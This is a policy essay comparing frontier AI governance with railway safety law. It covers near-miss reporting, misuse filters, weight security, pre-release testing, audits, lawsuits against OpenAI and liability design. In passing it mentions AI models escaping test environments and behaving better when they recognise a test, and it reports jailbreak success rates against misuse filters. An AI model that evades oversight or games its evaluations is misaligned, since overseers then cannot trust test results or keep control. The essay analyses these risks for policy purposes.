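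Investigating incidents works much less well for the harms that worry people most, such as an AI system helping to make a biological weapon or escaping human control, because there are no past disasters of these kinds to investigate. Kroll and colleagues think that speculating about such harms draws attention away from how real systems cause harm, and they reject questions about AI as "a disaster in itself". This is sensible advice for accident investigators, who need an accident to study. It is less convincing as advice to legislators, because the first case could be a catastrophe too severe to wait for.

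The usual reply is that near misses and tests can stand in for accidents. Railway history partly supports this. Drivers had missed signals at Ladbroke Grove before the crash there, which was a warning, and the Newark trials exposed the weakness of hand brakes without a crash. An AI model's failed attempt to get around its developer's controls could be just as informative as a train stopping a few yards past a red signal.

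Railway engineers had seen enough real collisions to judge how serious a near miss was. If one missed signal in a hundred leads to a collision, 200 missed signals a year should lead to about two collisions. Nobody knows what fraction of AI near misses would lead to a catastrophe. It could be one in ten or one in a million, so the same number of near misses could justify either an emergency order or only a brief mention in a report.

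AI models also often recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use than a brake test is of how a train will stop.

Even so, officials would learn more if they also received reports of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for recording near misses in AI, and they note that some researchers want developers to report every incident and near miss. That could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. California could start more narrowly by requiring developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any escape by a model from a test environment, whether or not anyone was hurt.

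## Required safeguards and liability for AI developers

The Armagh report led to compulsory brakes because it named a device that Parliament could require. American AI laws mostly let developers choose their own safeguards, so a developer can omit an important precaution without breaking any rule.

### What made a device worth requiring

Most of the devices that Parliament and Congress required had already worked in trials that outsiders could watch, as air brakes had at Newark and Burlington. Companies could add brakes and couplers to vehicles they already owned, so lawmakers did not have to wait for new ones. Inspectors could then test whether the devices worked. Positive train control shows the risk of requiring a technology before it is ready. Much of its software did not exist when Congress required it, and the railroads took twelve years to install it.

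A good brake also protected a company's passengers whatever its rivals did. An automatic coupler was of little use unless other railroads' cars had one too, so Congress gave every railroad the same deadline. A common deadline is harder to impose on AI, because California can't set one for a developer that sells nothing there, or for someone who has already downloaded a model. A law with limited reach should probably start with safeguards that help even if some developers lack them.

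### Misuse filters

A misuse filter screens users' requests and a model's answers, and blocks help with tasks such as making a biological weapon. In early 2025 Anthropic tested its filters on 10,000 computer-generated attempts to trick a model. The filters cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Running the model with them took about 24 per cent more computing power, and it refused slightly more harmless requests. Anthropic then invited the public to try to break the filters. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a single method that worked on every level.

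Anthropic ran these trials itself, whereas independent engineers supervised the ones at Newark. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has done its own testing, reported in December 2025 that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tried. But this was getting harder to do, as the time its experts needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Filters therefore seem good at stopping casual misuse but much less reliable against experts with enough time.

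A developer can add a filter to a model already in use, and an inspector can test the filter by trying to defeat it. A regulator could require, for instance, that a team of outside experts working for forty hours be unable to find a single method that defeats the filter on every banned subject. The British brake conditions similarly described what the brake had to do and left the design to the railway companies.

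The filter is less effective if rivals lag in adopting one, because someone planning an attack can use another company's model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025. Anyone could download both and run them without a filter. A filter on a stronger model is still useful, but only for restricting abilities that downloadable models do not yet have.

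### Protecting a model's weights

Whoever steals a model's weights can also run it without the developer's filters. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, described 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of protection. They thought no company could yet reach the highest level, which would withstand attacks by the most capable states. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than a hundred security controls in place, but did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

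One of those controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights fill two terabytes and the limit is ten megabytes a second, a thief would need about 56 hours to copy them, which gives the company's staff time to notice. An inspector could check the limit by trying to send a large file out.

It is hard to know how well weight protection works. No theft of a leading company's frontier weights has been publicly confirmed, but this is weak evidence, since California does not require developers to report a theft until it has led to death or injury. Even so, weight protection is probably the best safeguard to mandate, because developers can add it to the computers they already use, and it protects a company's own model even if a rival is careless. A law might have to keep some details secret, and a regulator could test the protection by hiring people to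 attempt a theft rather than by holding an open trial.

### Testing before release

Requiring developers by law to test a model before releasing it is much easier than deciding what counts as a pass. OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update and released it anyway. Models that recognise a test may also behave better during it. In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues refer to a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation".

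Developers also control the conditions of outside testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, down from months in the past. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside tests that use private information. The public rarely learns whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

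A useful first rule would therefore set the conditions of the test. It could give outside testers a minimum number of weeks, the version of the model that the company will release, and the right to publish. An official could check all of these without knowing what a safe model looks like. Such a rule would delay a careful developer by weeks while rivals not bound by it kept going, but testers would still find problems in that developer's own model. At Torksey, Captain Simmons tried to set a pass mark for a design that few people understood and got it wrong. An AI regulator that set one now could easily make the same mistake.

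### What an outside audit would check

An audit is a way to find out whether the other safeguards exist and work. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues want auditors to examine four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour, such as a model that pursues the wrong goal;
- theft of models or users' data; and
- social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

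The auditors would check whether each company's claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. These audits would go further than the Illinois audits due in 2028, which will compare each company only with its own standards.

The auditors would need to examine the model's internals and how the company trained it, read the company's governance records, find out how it allocates computing power, and interview staff. They might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They would also audit models that the company uses only internally, since a model can cause harm without being released.

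Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally, and want the leading companies to reach the second soon, where auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet perform audits at the third or fourth level. If a law required "an audit" without naming a level, a developer could therefore comply with one that depended mostly on its own word.

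It also matters who pays the inspectors. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 lived on fees from the boats' owners, and many of their inspections were worthless. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they propose a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and the industry. They would also stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and create a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal.

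Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and might gain business from it. The supervising body should therefore probably have members from outside the field, though the possible gain is no reason to reject the proposal. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December 2026. The quality of those audits will depend much more on the auditors' access and independence than on the date.

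### Voluntary safety bodies in aviation and nuclear power

Companies might agree on safeguards without a mandate. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied aviation and nuclear power and concluded that industry groups had been key to making both safer. They think similar groups could use AI companies' expertise without burdening them too heavily.

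The nuclear case shows that an industry safety group can inspect companies and press them to improve, but sometimes needs a regulator's power to get results. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect every plant and give it a confidential grade. In his 1994 history of the institute, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how it pressed one company for years about bad management at its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little result. In March 1987 the federal regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the board that the company's managers were to blame, and the top executives left.

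The institute had found the problem, but the company acted only when it could not sell electricity from the plant. Similarly, airlines share safety data and agree on improvements alongside a regulator that can ground their aircraft. AI developers have their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, but no American regulator has comparable power over them.

Nuclear companies also had a strong reason to watch one another, since a second serious accident could have closed all their plants. A disaster at one AI developer would hurt the others too, but AI developers compete more directly than electricity companies that each served their own region. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that comparisons can still be useful despite such differences, because learning that a policy would not transfer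 is itself a lesson. Here the lesson may be that AI developers could copy the institute's inspections and still lack whatever made nuclear companies respond to them.

### Rules that go out of date

The most serious objection to mandates is that AI changes too fast for them. A law written in 2023 might have required filters that nobody would now consider adequate. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its model and software.

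Legal thresholds based on computing can also become outdated as training methods improve. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. The law would then not cover a model as capable as those it covers now.

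The usual reply is that a legislature can set the result and let a regulator update the method. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this for thresholds, and say officials should be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. American brake law worked this way after 1903, when Congress let the ICC raise the minimum share of cars with working brakes.

The reply is convincing where someone can measure the result. An updated filter test, for example, would still measure whether experts can get past the filter. The reply is less convincing for a duty to make a model "safe", because a regulator would have to invent the standard as well as the method. Discretion also gives companies something to bargain over, as the long delay over British brake levers showed. A minimum written into the law, like the one for brakes, would limit what companies could gain by lobbying the regulator.

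### The lawsuits against OpenAI

People harmed by an AI system can sue without waiting for any of these rules. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had told him more than a hundred times to seek help and had not caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it.

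In February 2026 a California court grouped *Raine* with other cases so that one judge could manage them (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The group began with twelve cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026) and had grown to 33 by 1 December (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). In August the judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the team of lawyers who would lead the families' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). More than fifteen months after the Raines sued, no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI is liable for their son's death.

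Other cases concern violence against third parties. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling let the suit continue alongside the state cases but did not find OpenAI at fault.

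After a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia in February 2026, the families of seven victims sued, claiming that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). Thirty more people who had been at the school sued in September, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

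OpenAI also faces a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes the company's defence that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That argument would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge if the families can prove that OpenAI had flagged the account. But a company that loses a case because its own monitoring found a danger may monitor less carefully unless the law also requires monitoring.

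### Product or service?

What the families must prove depends on whether ChatGPT is legally a product. In most American states, a company that sells a defective product is strictly liable, so it must pay for the harm even if it took reasonable care. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service. If the courts agree, the families will generally have to prove negligence, which requires showing what a careful developer would have done differently.

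In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot a 14-year-old had used before his death. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case. Calling the ruling AI's "Big Tobacco Moment", as a journalist quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) did, now looks premature.

A California jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The verdict should encourage the families suing OpenAI, since it shows a jury will blame a digital design for a user's injury. But because the verdict was based on negligence, it did not settle whether software is a product.

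The suits could also reveal some of what an accident investigation would, because American courts let each side demand relevant documents from the other before a trial. The families' lawyers could ask for OpenAI's internal safety evaluations. In a railway case, similar documents might have shown whether managers had refused to buy better brakes. But a settlement can keep the documents secret, and a family has no duty to tell other users what went wrong.

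### States that sue over safety claims

States are asking for much larger sums. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. The eight states' main complaint is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Iowa has brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of AI agents, which act on their own for long periods.

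Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November for at least $2.035 billion, which is more than two thousand times California's maximum fine for one breach of SB 53. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports the state's claim that a version of ChatGPT for teenagers failed to alert parents when their children asked about suicide or eating disorders. An OpenAI spokesman said the company wants policies "that apply to the entire AI industry and not just one company". Northern railroads wanted much the same in 1893, though they were asking for a law rather than responding to a lawsuit.

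These suits can make a voluntary promise binding after the fact, because a company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may be deceiving its customers. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. However, a company can protect itself from such suits by promising less, which would not exempt it from a required safeguard.

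### Strict liability and harms too large to pay for

Some legal scholars want strict liability for dangerous AI whether or not it counts as a product. In a 2024 paper, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University and one of Brundage's co-authors, argued that courts should treat training and releasing the most advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Victims would then not have to prove that the developer was careless. That can be hard to prove because developers employ many of the people who could say what careful work looks like, just as railways employed most of the experts in the Eastern Counties trial.

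The case against strict liability is that developers do not collect all the benefits of their models. If a chatbot's medical advice saved ten lives and caused one death, a strictly liable developer would pay for the death and earn nothing extra for the lives saved. The developer might then stop the chatbot from giving medical advice. Weil's proposal partly avoids this problem by concentrating on unusual dangers.

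Strict liability is also limited by how much a company can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The average harm is $1 billion a year. If the developer can pay at most $100 billion, its own average cost is only $100 million a year. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of harm a year on average, but would save the developer only $50 million. The developer would lose money by buying the safeguard, even if courts always held it liable.

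These figures are invented, but the problem is real for the largest disasters. A developer's stock market value would not solve it, because its shares would probably collapse after such a disaster.

Compulsory insurance could help by making more money available and charging the developer for it in advance. The table continues the example, assuming that insurers know the risk, charge exactly what they expect to pay, and cut the premium when the developer adds the safeguard:

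| Most that victims could recover | Average yearly cost to the developer | Saving from the safeguard | Worth $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (no insurance) | $100 million | $50 million | No |
| $200 billion | $200 million | $100 million | No |
| $400 billion | $400 million | $200 million | Just |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million | Yes |

The developer would need $300 billion of insurance, on top of its own $100 billion, before the safeguard paid for itself. American nuclear plants, which must carry insurance by law, together have about $16 billion available for an accident. In 2024 Cristian Trout proposed a version of the nuclear system for AI, in which developers would be strictly liable up to a limit and would have to insure against that liability. The public or the government would bear any losses above the limit, so developers would have no added incentive to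 prevent them.

Private insurers may not want even the smaller risks. Some have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule on these requests quickly and to buy AI only from companies whose insurance explicitly covers it. An insurer would have good reason to demand an audit only if it charged careful developers less. Small American coal mines had little reason to prevent accidents when they all paid much the same premium.

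### Damages for near misses

Some harms would be too large for a developer to pay for, so Weil proposes charging developers when something smaller goes wrong. If a model causes a limited injury in a way that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer had taken. In the example, victims could never recover the last $900 billion, so the developer escapes liability for an average of $900 million of harm a year. If such a near miss happens on average once in twenty years, punitive damages of $18 billion each time would make up the difference.

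The courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000 a year, the right figure would be $180 million, a hundredth as much. A jury would have little basis for choosing between the two figures.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual damages. If the near miss did $50 million of harm, an award of $18 billion would be 360 times as much. The Court has sometimes considered the harm that could have happened, so a judge might allow more than ten times, but it would be risky to base a safety policy on that.

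Large near-miss damages would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, the events officials most need to hear about. A legislature could reduce the damages for companies that reported promptly, or charge the full amount only to companies that hid a near miss. Either change would tie the payment less closely to the risk.

### Taking away a defence

The 1893 coupler law and the 1908 liability Act both took legal defences away from railroads that had broken a safety law. An AI law could do the same. For example, it could require chatbot developers to alert parents when a child discusses self-harm. A developer could then argue that the child had misused the product or broken its terms of use only if its alerts worked, so installing them would help it in future lawsuits. Courts would enforce much of the law, so a small regulator would not have to find every breach.

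Since January 2026, California has barred any company that developed, altered or used an AI system from defending itself against a claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. But this rule applies to careful and careless companies alike, so it gives them no particular reason to add a safeguard.

A new European Union directive on defective products comes closer to the 1893 rule. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. If a victim shows that a product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Lawyers will probably argue over which duties in the AI Act count as such requirements.

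In the United States, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 took the opposite approach. It would have protected developers from many lawsuits over professionals' use of their AI systems if they published certain documents about those systems. A developer could have earned that protection without making its model any safer. British opponents of compulsory railway safety rules had feared a similar result, in which a company would install the required bell and neglect everything else.

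It would still be hard to prove that a missing safeguard caused the harm. When bumpers crushed Johnson's hand at Promontory, couplers that locked together would clearly have kept him out from between the cars. It is much less certain that an alert would have saved a particular teenager. A legislature could make the developer prove that the missing safeguard made no difference. The 1838 steamboat law put a similar burden on owners after an explosion, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money. AI developers are far richer and already face dozens of suits, so the same rule would probably affect them more.

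Removing a defence would do little about the largest risks. It makes a developer more likely to lose a lawsuit, but a developer with $100 billion still cannot pay for $1 trillion of harm.
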